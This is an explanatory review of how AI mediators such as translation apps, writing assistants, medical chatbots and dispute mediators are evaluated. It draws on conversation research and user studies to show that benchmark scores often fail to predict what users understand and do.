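# Evaluating AI Systems That Mediate Communication: Misunderstanding, Reliance and Outcomes for Users

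## What AI mediators do and how people reach understanding

An AI mediator is an AI system that conveys what one party means or knows to another. Examples include a phone app that translates between a tourist and a shopkeeper, and a chatbot that explains tenancy law to somebody who has never read a statute. Developers mostly evaluate such systems by scoring the text they produce, but the people on either side want to understand each other and act well on what they have understood. Those outcomes are harder to measure, and measuring them requires some knowledge of how people reach understanding without AI.

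### Four kinds of AI mediator

Interpreters and translators are the most familiar AI mediators. For example, an app can translate messages between a tenant who writes in Indonesian and a landlord who reads and replies in Korean. Haznitrama and Oh (2026) note in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* that such systems now run in chat and voice modes and in real-time features on ordinary devices. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) uses "machine interpreting" only for live translation, where listeners use the output immediately, before anyone can correct it.

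A rewriter or summariser changes the wording, length or tone of a message. For example, an assistant might soften an office worker's blunt email to the boss. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with a prototype chat in which two people, Alice and Bob, never exchange messages directly. Each talks to an agent that stands in for the other. If Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, her agent extracts the fact and passes it to Bob's agent, which brings it up at a suitable moment. One proposed setting removes the emotional outbursts from a political argument and passes on only the core arguments.

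An adviser conveys expert knowledge to a lay person, such as a driver who wants to contest a parking ticket. *Beyond Chat* (Zhou, 2025) classifies such legal-help services in the same "mediator" role as translation tools because both help people deal with something they cannot understand on their own, whether a foreign language or a bureaucracy.

The last kind of system helps disputing parties, such as two roommates who have fallen out, work towards a settlement. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared an AI mediator with a human one in preparing for a roommate conflict, before the parties meet. Hale and Gratch (2026) studied the dispute itself in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. Their participants had a novice human mediator, an AI mediator or no mediator.

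The term "AI mediator" overlaps with an existing research term. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach a communicative or interpersonal goal. The agent may do anything from correcting a spelling to writing the whole message, and the sender may approve every change or supervise hardly anything. The agent may also serve the sender, the receiver or both. Google Translate is the paper's example of a tool that lets both sides converse.

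Translators and rewriters fit this definition, but most advisers do not. Hancock and colleagues exclude assistants such as Siri and Alexa because these represent no other person. A general chatbot that explains parking law represents nobody either, though one that answers clients in a law firm's name arguably represents the firm. Dispute mediators are harder to classify. A system that rephrases one roommate's complaint for the other is modifying a message on somebody's behalf, but one that proposes its own compromise speaks for neither roommate and does not clearly fit the 2020 definition. The wider term "AI mediator" covers all four kinds of system because they pose much the same problem for an evaluator. In each, something that one party means or knows has to reach another, who will then act on it.

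### Grounding

Saying a sentence is not enough to tell somebody something. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with a recorded conversation in which Alan says "do you and your husband have a car" and Barbara answers "have a car?" Alan has said the question but has not yet managed to ask it, because Barbara has not understood him. The two of them seem to believe that she has understood the question only after he says "yeah" and she answers "no."

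Clark and Brennan call this work grounding, the collective process by which people try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person presents an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood, and the first person registers that evidence. A listener may fail to notice the utterance, notice it without making out the words, or make out the words without understanding what the speaker meant. When Barbara asks "have a car?", Alan can tell roughly which part of his utterance gave her trouble.

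Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming success until somebody objects. This evidence includes acknowledgements ("uh huh" or a nod) and unbroken attention, but a good deal of it comes from whether the listener's next turn fits what was said. When Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico replies "Awright, where should I meet him?", the reply reveals the misunderstanding.

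How much evidence of understanding people seek depends on their purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator over 70% of the time, whereas people don't usually repeat gossip back. It also depends on the medium, because each medium makes some techniques easier and others harder. A listener on the telephone can say "okay" without interrupting, but in a typed conversation the same word is hard to time and may interrupt the other person's typing.

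### Repair

When people see evidence of trouble in a conversation, they repair it. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) draws on recordings of everyday talk and distinguishes the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Each can be either the speaker whose words caused the trouble or someone else, which gives four types of repair. The exchanges below come from those recordings, with the spelling tidied.

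| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | A student mentions people who "were gone this year, I mean this quarter", and her listener says "Yeah." |
| The listener | The speaker | Dan has just said that Al is in today. "He is?" asks Roger, and Dan replies, "Well he was." |
| The speaker | The listener | A man talking about a Mr Watts says "I can't think of his first name", and his listener supplies it: "Dan Watts." |
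| The listener | The listener | A woman says that her group in the gym was "just playing around". "Fooling around," her friend puts in, and she agrees. |

Schegloff and colleagues chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people often repair things that were not mistakes, such as a name they can't recall, and let real mistakes pass. Speakers do most of the repairing, usually within the same turn. Listeners start repairs mainly in the turn right after the trouble, and these repairs tend to take several turns. Schegloff and colleagues report that the vast majority of repairs succeed quickly.

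Repair is also very common. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, or one about every 1.4 minutes. The count excludes repairs that speakers started themselves and problems that nobody noticed. The rate is also a poor baseline for medical consultations, because it comes from relaxed talk among family and friends.

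Listeners in all twelve languages asked for clarification in the same three basic ways. They could leave the problem open ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what they had heard ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to use the most specific form they could, which saves the speaker work. Nearly half of these requests repeated some or all of the speaker's own words. In translated talk, repeating a word back helps only if the speaker can recognise it after it has been translated twice.

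### How a mediator can hide the trouble

These processes depend on people being able to see signs of a misunderstanding. Telephones and email make grounding harder, but they deliver the words that the sender chose. An AI mediator can replace those words and, in doing so, remove the signs that people have misunderstood each other.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, built an experiment in a Washington museum around a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something and was retracing her steps. One of her messages, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages"), described a patch of floor near an elevator. The English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages." This is grammatical, and it fits a different spot in the museum, a wall of sticky notes where visitors write down a favourite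 foreign word.

Participants in the experiment only had to choose between pictures of the two places. Suppose instead that a helper in a live chat received the same translation and typed back "Okay, I'll look there", and the app put this into flawless Spanish. The helper has no reason to ask "Huh?", because the sentence made sense. The woman who lost her things has no reason to rephrase, because she gets an acknowledgement and a next turn that fits, which is the positive evidence that Clark and Brennan say people look for. Both believe they have understood each other, and the helper walks to the wrong wall. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this an undetected misunderstanding, meaning that the received meaning differs from the intended one and neither party notices.

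A clumsier translation might have served them better, because awkward errors can be easier to notice. Another message in the experiment mentioned a stringed instrument in a display case, and the translation called it a "bristle instrument", which is odd enough to make some readers stop. Among the 452 visitors who took part, those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward errors like this one but missed errors of meaning in fluent translations, while those who knew no Spanish missed both kinds.

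A human interpreter who mishears can say so or ask the speaker to repeat. Fantinuoli argues that current machine interpreters have no way to do this and, given unclear input, typically produce the most probable output without telling the listener it is doubtful. This is a conceptual argument about system design with no experiment behind it, though the museum result fits it well. Abbaschian raises a further concern, citing a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie which found that people try less often to repair misunderstandings when they know they are addressing an artificial agent.

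*Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings of online meetings in which people spoke different languages and relied on automatic speech translation. Two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings in 14 meetings, and in 42.9% of these the speakers gave no sign of having noticed. The estimate is rough because the annotators worked from English translations, the total may count some misunderstandings twice (both annotators read most of the meetings), and many participants could have spoken English to each other but had agreed not to.

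The translation software was also weak by current standards. It included a small version of the translation model NLLB. In Haznitrama and Oh's tests of six-turn conversations, a larger version of NLLB met 45% of the criteria, while interpreters built on stronger language models met 92% to 94%. Better translation should reduce misunderstandings, but it could increase the share that go unnoticed, because garbled output is one of the things that prompt people to ask what was meant.

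### Output, understanding and action

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators use to score a system's outputs without involving its real users. Haznitrama and Oh built a benchmark of 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles, covering every direction of translation among Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scenario, a language model writes a checklist of yes/no criteria, about 16 on average, for whether the translation keeps the content, does what the speaker was trying to do, and suits the relationship between the two people. An AI judge (a language model that scores in place of a human rater) then decides whether the translation meets each criterion. The translation's score is the share of criteria it meets.

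In one scenario, an Indonesian speaker tells Zhiya that they cannot change the past. Google Translate rendered this in formal Korean. CometKiwi, an automatic metric that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, scored the result 0.895, which put it in the top quarter. The translation met 2 of the 23 checklist criteria, because it was cold in a scene that called for warmth. The checklist clearly detects a problem that the older metric misses, but both scores rate a text. Although the judge sees a reply from a simulated user, a language model that plays the recipient, no actual Korean speaker received the message, so neither score measures whether a person would feel consoled or rebuffed.

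An evaluator can therefore score three things: the output, the understanding it produces, and the action that follows. These correspond to three questions Warren Weaver asked in 1949 when he extended Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of signals: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how far the received meaning affects conduct in the way the sender wanted. Aoyama et al. and Abbaschian both apply Weaver's scheme to communication through AI. Output quality matches Weaver's first question only loosely, because Shannon was concerned with accurate transmission, and a translation app can transmit every character accurately and still mistranslate.

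| AI mediator | Output | Understanding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter or translator | Is the translated message accurate and natural? | Which place does the helper think the message describes? | Does the helper find the lost item? |
| Rewriter or summariser | Does the softened email still contain the request? | Does the boss know what the worker wants, and how urgently? | Does the boss deal with it in time? |
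| Adviser | Is the explanation of the parking rules correct? | Can the driver say which rule applies to this ticket? | Does the driver appeal when there is a case, and pay when there is none? |
| Dispute mediator | Do the mediator's messages suggest workable trade-offs? | Does each roommate know what matters most to the other? | Do they reach a deal that leaves both better off? |

Understanding and action are user-centred outcomes, which cover what users understand, decide, do or suffer. A change in the output does not necessarily change them. Xiao and colleagues designed the bad translation "bristle instrument" as an error without impact, one that still pointed readers to the right picture. Hale and Gratch found that their AI mediator sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs than novice human mediators did, a clear difference in output. It was also significantly better at reducing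 negative emotion. The evidence that it helped people reach better joint deals was weaker, because the effect was only marginally significant and depended on how much room for joint gain the dispute offered. With advisers, good understanding can still lead to a bad outcome. A driver may understand a chatbot's advice perfectly, follow it exactly and lose the appeal because the advice was wrong, which is a case of over-reliance.

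## Why benchmark scores do not predict what users achieve

An evaluator who scores output, understanding and action on the same cases can see how much users benefit from a system's ability. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this for chatbots that give medical advice. On their own, the chatbots almost always identified what might be wrong with a patient. People who used the same chatbots were worse at this than people who mostly searched the web, and no better at deciding where to seek care.

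### Ten medical scenarios

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten short medical scenarios. Participants imagined that they were the patient, at home, deciding what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

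Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one it was. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

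In each response, participants answered two questions. One asked which healthcare service the patient needed, which tests what participants would do. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. The other question asked for all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice, which tests what they have understood.

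Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on the best service. Decision accuracy is the share of users' final decisions that match an independently established correct answer, which here is the service the doctors agreed on. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario, and Bean and colleagues merged the four lists. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list, with some allowance for spelling.

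Bean and colleagues tested the models without users by giving each one the full text of every scenario and asking it the same two questions 60 times per scenario.

### How the right answer got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
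| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | no significant difference |

The 47% figure comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a news report on the study. It is consistent with the paper itself, in which Bean and colleagues report that the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users.

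The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% when they had only what a participant told them. Bean and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not give the models necessary information.

Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. Judging by the figures, this happened in roughly half of the conversations in which the model had mentioned a relevant condition. One reason was that the models also made many irrelevant suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so their choices were only slightly better than the models' suggestions overall.

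The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. One match was enough, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who named only one. But the rule can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because both groups answered the same question and were scored the same way.

The gap was smaller for the choice of service, which matters more to a patient. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases on average, and participants overall were right in 43.0%. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people using it. All four groups of participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

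### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say.

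The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

The most alarming example comes from the scenario of the student with the headache, who had bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. The two messages were very similar, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked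 the other participant how the headache started. GPT-4o gave confident advice without that detail, and the participant had no way of knowing that it mattered.

Some conversations recovered from a misunderstanding. In one, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion. This is ordinary conversational repair, and it depended on the participant noticing that something was wrong. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem is, but they show that information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant.

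### Exam questions as a predictor

Developers often cite scores on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, to support claims about their models' medical ability. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, and compared each model's score on these questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

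The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score exceeded the share of its users who named a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30, it also exceeded their decision accuracy. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a high score on questions about a condition did not mean that users would do well in the matching scenario. An evaluator therefore could not predict users' results by subtracting a constant from the exam scores. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because only six of the questions related to tinnitus and ten to bleeding around the brain, and 30 data points are not many for estimating a correlation. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated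 users in place of the participants, and these predicted the human results poorly too.

### What the exam leaves out

A medical exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, because somebody has already decided which symptoms matter and put them in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the work that comes before this point the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors have long closed it by taking the patient's history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

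Patients who type into a chatbot have to do this work themselves. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports on 15 people who used ordinary chatbots for health information. Six worried about leaving something important out of their first message. Four tried to remember what doctors had asked them on past visits, such as when a symptom began and how severe it felt, and used those questions as a checklist.

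A chatbot could ask the questions instead. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models do this by revealing each case a little at a time. The study ran 11 models with and without a short instruction about the task. Even with the instruction, only 33.5% of responses asked for more information when that was the correct step. The models often recommended a particular kind of care before they had the facts to justify it.

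Asking users questions seems to help. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, for example by asking when a symptom began and where it was, as doctors learn to do. Among users who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, these four listed that diagnosis in their top five suggestions more often than the user-led version did. Their accuracy was about 28% higher on average.

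Most public benchmarks cannot detect this difference, because the model gets one message and has to answer it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer health queries from six benchmarks and found that 91.9% consisted of a single turn.

Even a benchmark that allowed questions would normally stop once the model had answered. In the Bean study, participants still had to pick the relevant condition from several suggestions at that point, and many picked the wrong one or none. A thorough interview might reduce this problem by letting the model give a shorter, more accurate list. Breda and colleagues did not test this, since they scored the chatbots' diagnoses and not the users' conclusions.

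### Limits of the study and newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The participants were role-playing, so they had no pain or fear to motivate them and had to pass on symptoms they had read about. A person with a real stomach ache knows where it hurts without checking a text but may be too worried to describe it well, so it is hard to say whether role-playing made the results better or worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

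Despite the models' high scores, chatbots in the study brought no measurable benefit over the sources people already used. But the study does not show that they led people to worse decisions about care, because chatbot users chose the right service about as often as the control group.

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Several later studies bear on this question without settling it:

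- Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran the closest match, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, between April and July 2025. In this trial, 6,360 lay people first judged a medical case unaided and then judged it again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.
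- Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting for *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. It compares a standard chatbot with a structured one designed to deal with incomplete symptom reports and misread advice, the two problems that Bean and colleagues identified.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Participants who used a structured assistant more often felt prepared for their doctor's appointment than those who used a minimally instructed chatbot. Clinicians also rated the structured assistant's conversations as more comprehensive. Neither measure shows whether participants made better decisions.

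Whether users feel helped is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. In the Bean study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they did worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing a service.

People with medical training can benefit much more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students are better able than lay people to judge which findings to mention and which suggestions to take seriously, which fits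 Bean and colleagues' explanation of their own result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 qualified doctors also benefited from a model but tended to follow it when it was wrong.

None of these studies reports how often lay users of a 2025 or 2026 model choose the right course of action, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed for them.

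### The same gap outside medicine

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, looked for a similar gap in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and checked them for errors. They tested GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, on each question 50 times. They also paid online participants to answer some of the questions alone and others after chatting with one of the two models, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

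On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the smaller model. When people used the models, the difference shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points if they first tried to answer unaided. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device if people do almost as well with it.

The difference shrank because people got less out of GPT-4o than it could deliver and caught some of the smaller model's mistakes. With GPT-4o, people did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the smaller model, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

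Chang and colleagues also examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly all 50 times when tested alone. In only 36% of these conversations had GPT-4o given the correct answer and the participant still ended with a wrong one. In the rest, the model had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant had asked a related but different question or left out a necessary number. Participants in the Bean study also left information out of their opening messages, but the omissions here are more surprising because participants had the full question on the screen. Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks the question more or less as written, the model answers and the user accepts the answer.

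The participants in ChatBench did benefit from the chatbots. Those who first answered a question alone and then used a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This looks more favourable than the result of the medical study by Bean and colleagues, but that study's control group could consult the NHS website, while ChatBench compared chatbot users with people who had no help.

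### When the benchmark is too harsh

A benchmark can also make a system look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health chatbot on triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Their prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and forbade it to ask questions.

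Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how far this result depended on the prompt. In one experiment, they gave five models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of their answers when they had to choose a lettered option, but every time when they could reply in their own words. The other two models were right every time in both formats.

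In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued more generally that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They withdrew that claim after a larger experiment. They tested six models on the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, varying both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Only four of the cases were clear emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, 4 emergencies |
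|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text made the models look worse, especially in emergencies, partly because of how the replies were scored. Two AI judges converted each free-text reply into one of the four letters. In one case the patient had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but no test results. The models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges often scored this as C, "within 24–48 hours", which counts as under-triage. A doctor reviewed a sample of the replies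 and rated the one for this case as appropriate and safe.

In about 60% of the free-text replies, the advice depended on information the model did not yet have. In a real conversation, the patient would report the glucose reading and the model would revise its advice. A test that ends after one message has to treat the first reply as the final recommendation.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produced new replies, so their experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The emergency figures rest on only two diagnoses. Still, a failure rate that varies between 17% and 50% depending on the wording and answer format is not a reliable estimate of how often a chatbot would endanger its users.

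### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are much cheaper and faster than studies with people. Bean and colleagues needed nearly eight weeks to collect their data and had to replace 98 participants after the models failed to respond in time. Their paper appeared 16 months later. A developer can run a benchmark the day a new model is ready and again after every change. Benchmarks also allow fair comparisons, because every model gets the same items, and they can include emergencies without putting a patient at risk.

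The work on triage formats depended on these advantages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could change one feature of the test at a time because the cases were fixed and public, and they collected 2,520 replies from six models without recruiting patients. A comparable experiment with people would have needed a separate group for each format.

An evaluator can use a benchmark to decide which systems are worth testing with people. If a model can't identify a medical condition from a complete description, its users are unlikely to get the right answer from it, though the evaluator should first check that the answer format didn't cause the failure. A high score is a reason to run a study with users, because it doesn't show whether they will supply the right information and recognise good advice.

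Better benchmark design can also bring scores closer to users' results. When Chang and colleagues tested the models in the usual way, by asking for only an answer letter, the scores differed from those of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. Even then, the scores only weakly predicted which questions people would get right with a model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, compared with the roughly 0.9 expected if users had matched the model's own performance.

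## Choosing outcomes and designing a study with people

When evaluators test an AI mediator with people, their choice of tasks and correct answers can decide the result. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a translation app works at its reception desk. A patient might be pleased with the app even if the receptionist books the wrong appointment. The app might also be worse than an interpreter but far better than pointing and gesturing, which people do when no interpreter is free. Before recruiting anyone, the hospital has to decide whose outcome to measure, what that person should be able to do after the conversation, what counts as the correct answer, and what to compare the app with.

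### Whose outcome counts

Senders know what they meant, so it is hard to judge a message without them. But they often can't tell what the receiver got, especially in a language they don't read. Receivers act on the message, so their understanding is usually more informative, though they too can miss a misunderstanding. Third parties may bear the consequences without having chosen to use the system. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the example of a user who trusts a biased model and makes a discriminatory hiring decision, which harms the applicant.

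An AI mediator can please senders while giving receivers a false impression of them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then produced its own version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better than their own words.

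Röttger and colleagues also showed the paragraphs to 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. Without these ratings, the system would have looked like a success. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme. Yet when the researchers warned a new group of writers that this tends to happen, the writers edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much.

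The distortions affected what readers did. In a game with real money, each reader had 20 pence and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, who might return part. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when AI had written the paragraph, and the difference was largest where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the exaggeration by having the model write several drafts and choosing the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A developer who measured only writers' preferences would reject this method.

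An evaluator who can measure only one outcome should usually measure it for the person who acts on the message. In the hospital that person is often the receptionist, but when a nurse explains how to take a medicine, it is the patient. In a dispute both parties act, so the evaluator needs results for both.

### What people should be able to do afterwards

Professional translators work from a brief that specifies who will read the translation and for what purpose. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, recommend that evaluators use a similar brief, because whether a translation is good enough depends on its purpose. Someone skimming foreign news can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in discharge instructions from an emergency department. A brief for the reception desk might require the receptionist to book the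 right clinic on the right day and to know whether the patient needs a wheelchair.

The task can be very small. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, asked people to count how many individuals a text was about. They chose this task partly because of news reports that asylum applications had failed after "I" was mistranslated as "we", making it look as though several people were applying. Each of the 360 English texts described one person, such as an architect who was happy to discuss her career. Four models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the individuals in the translations.

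EuroLLM 22B had the highest automatic quality scores in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted the people in the story correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower on quality, and its readers were right 87% to 89% of the time. When readers counted too many people, it was often because the translation switched from "her" to "his" partway through, making one person seem like two.

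A narrow task like this makes it easy to see which error caused the failure. But it doesn't reliably predict whether an asylum officer would reach the right decision, since the officer also has a file, an interview and perhaps doubts about the translation. A realistic task is closer to what matters, but a wrong decision could have many causes. The evaluator can reduce this problem by measuring understanding as well as action. If the receptionist books the wrong clinic, asking them what the patient wanted will show whether the problem was the translation or the booking system.

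*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against measures that are easy to score but miss the ability in question. Speed is one such measure, since a translation app can halve the length of a conversation at the desk when the patient gives up trying to explain.

### What the correct answer is and who sets it

| What sets the answer | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
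|---|---|---|---|
| The test materials | The text is about one architect | Nobody has to make a judgement | Few real situations are so clear |
| Independent experts | Doctors agree which service a patient needs | It works even when the user and the AI are both wrong | Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree |
| The sender's meaning | A translation should keep the dose the speaker mentioned | It tests directly whether the message arrived | The sender may have the dose wrong |
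| The parties' own priorities | Each roommate says how much each issue matters | It imposes no outside view of a fair deal | Priorities can change during the conversation |

The right standard depends on the kind of mediator. An interpreter has to convey what the speaker said, even when the speaker is mistaken, so the natural standard is the speaker's meaning. Advice about a parking ticket has to be legally correct, so an expert needs to judge it.

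Some questions have no correct answer. If a chatbot talks somebody out of supporting a four-day working week, the evaluator can report that the person changed their mind but can't count the change as an improvement.

### What to compare the mediator with

A study can compare an AI mediator with no mediator, to see whether it adds anything, or with a human, to see whether it could replace one. But most people deciding whether to adopt a system want to know how it compares with what they would otherwise use, which may be neither. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, often with publicly available tools on their own devices. At some reception desks, therefore, staff without a new translation app would usually use one they already have.

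*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* shows why a study of AI mediation needs a comparison group with no mediator. In this experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes with either an AI or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. No group prepared without a mediator, so the confidence might have come simply from spending ten minutes thinking about the dispute. The paper cites a survey in which 34% of mediators skipped substantive conversations before the session in civil cases and 61% skipped them in family cases. For many people, then, the realistic alternative to preparing with an AI is no preparation, which the experiment did not test.

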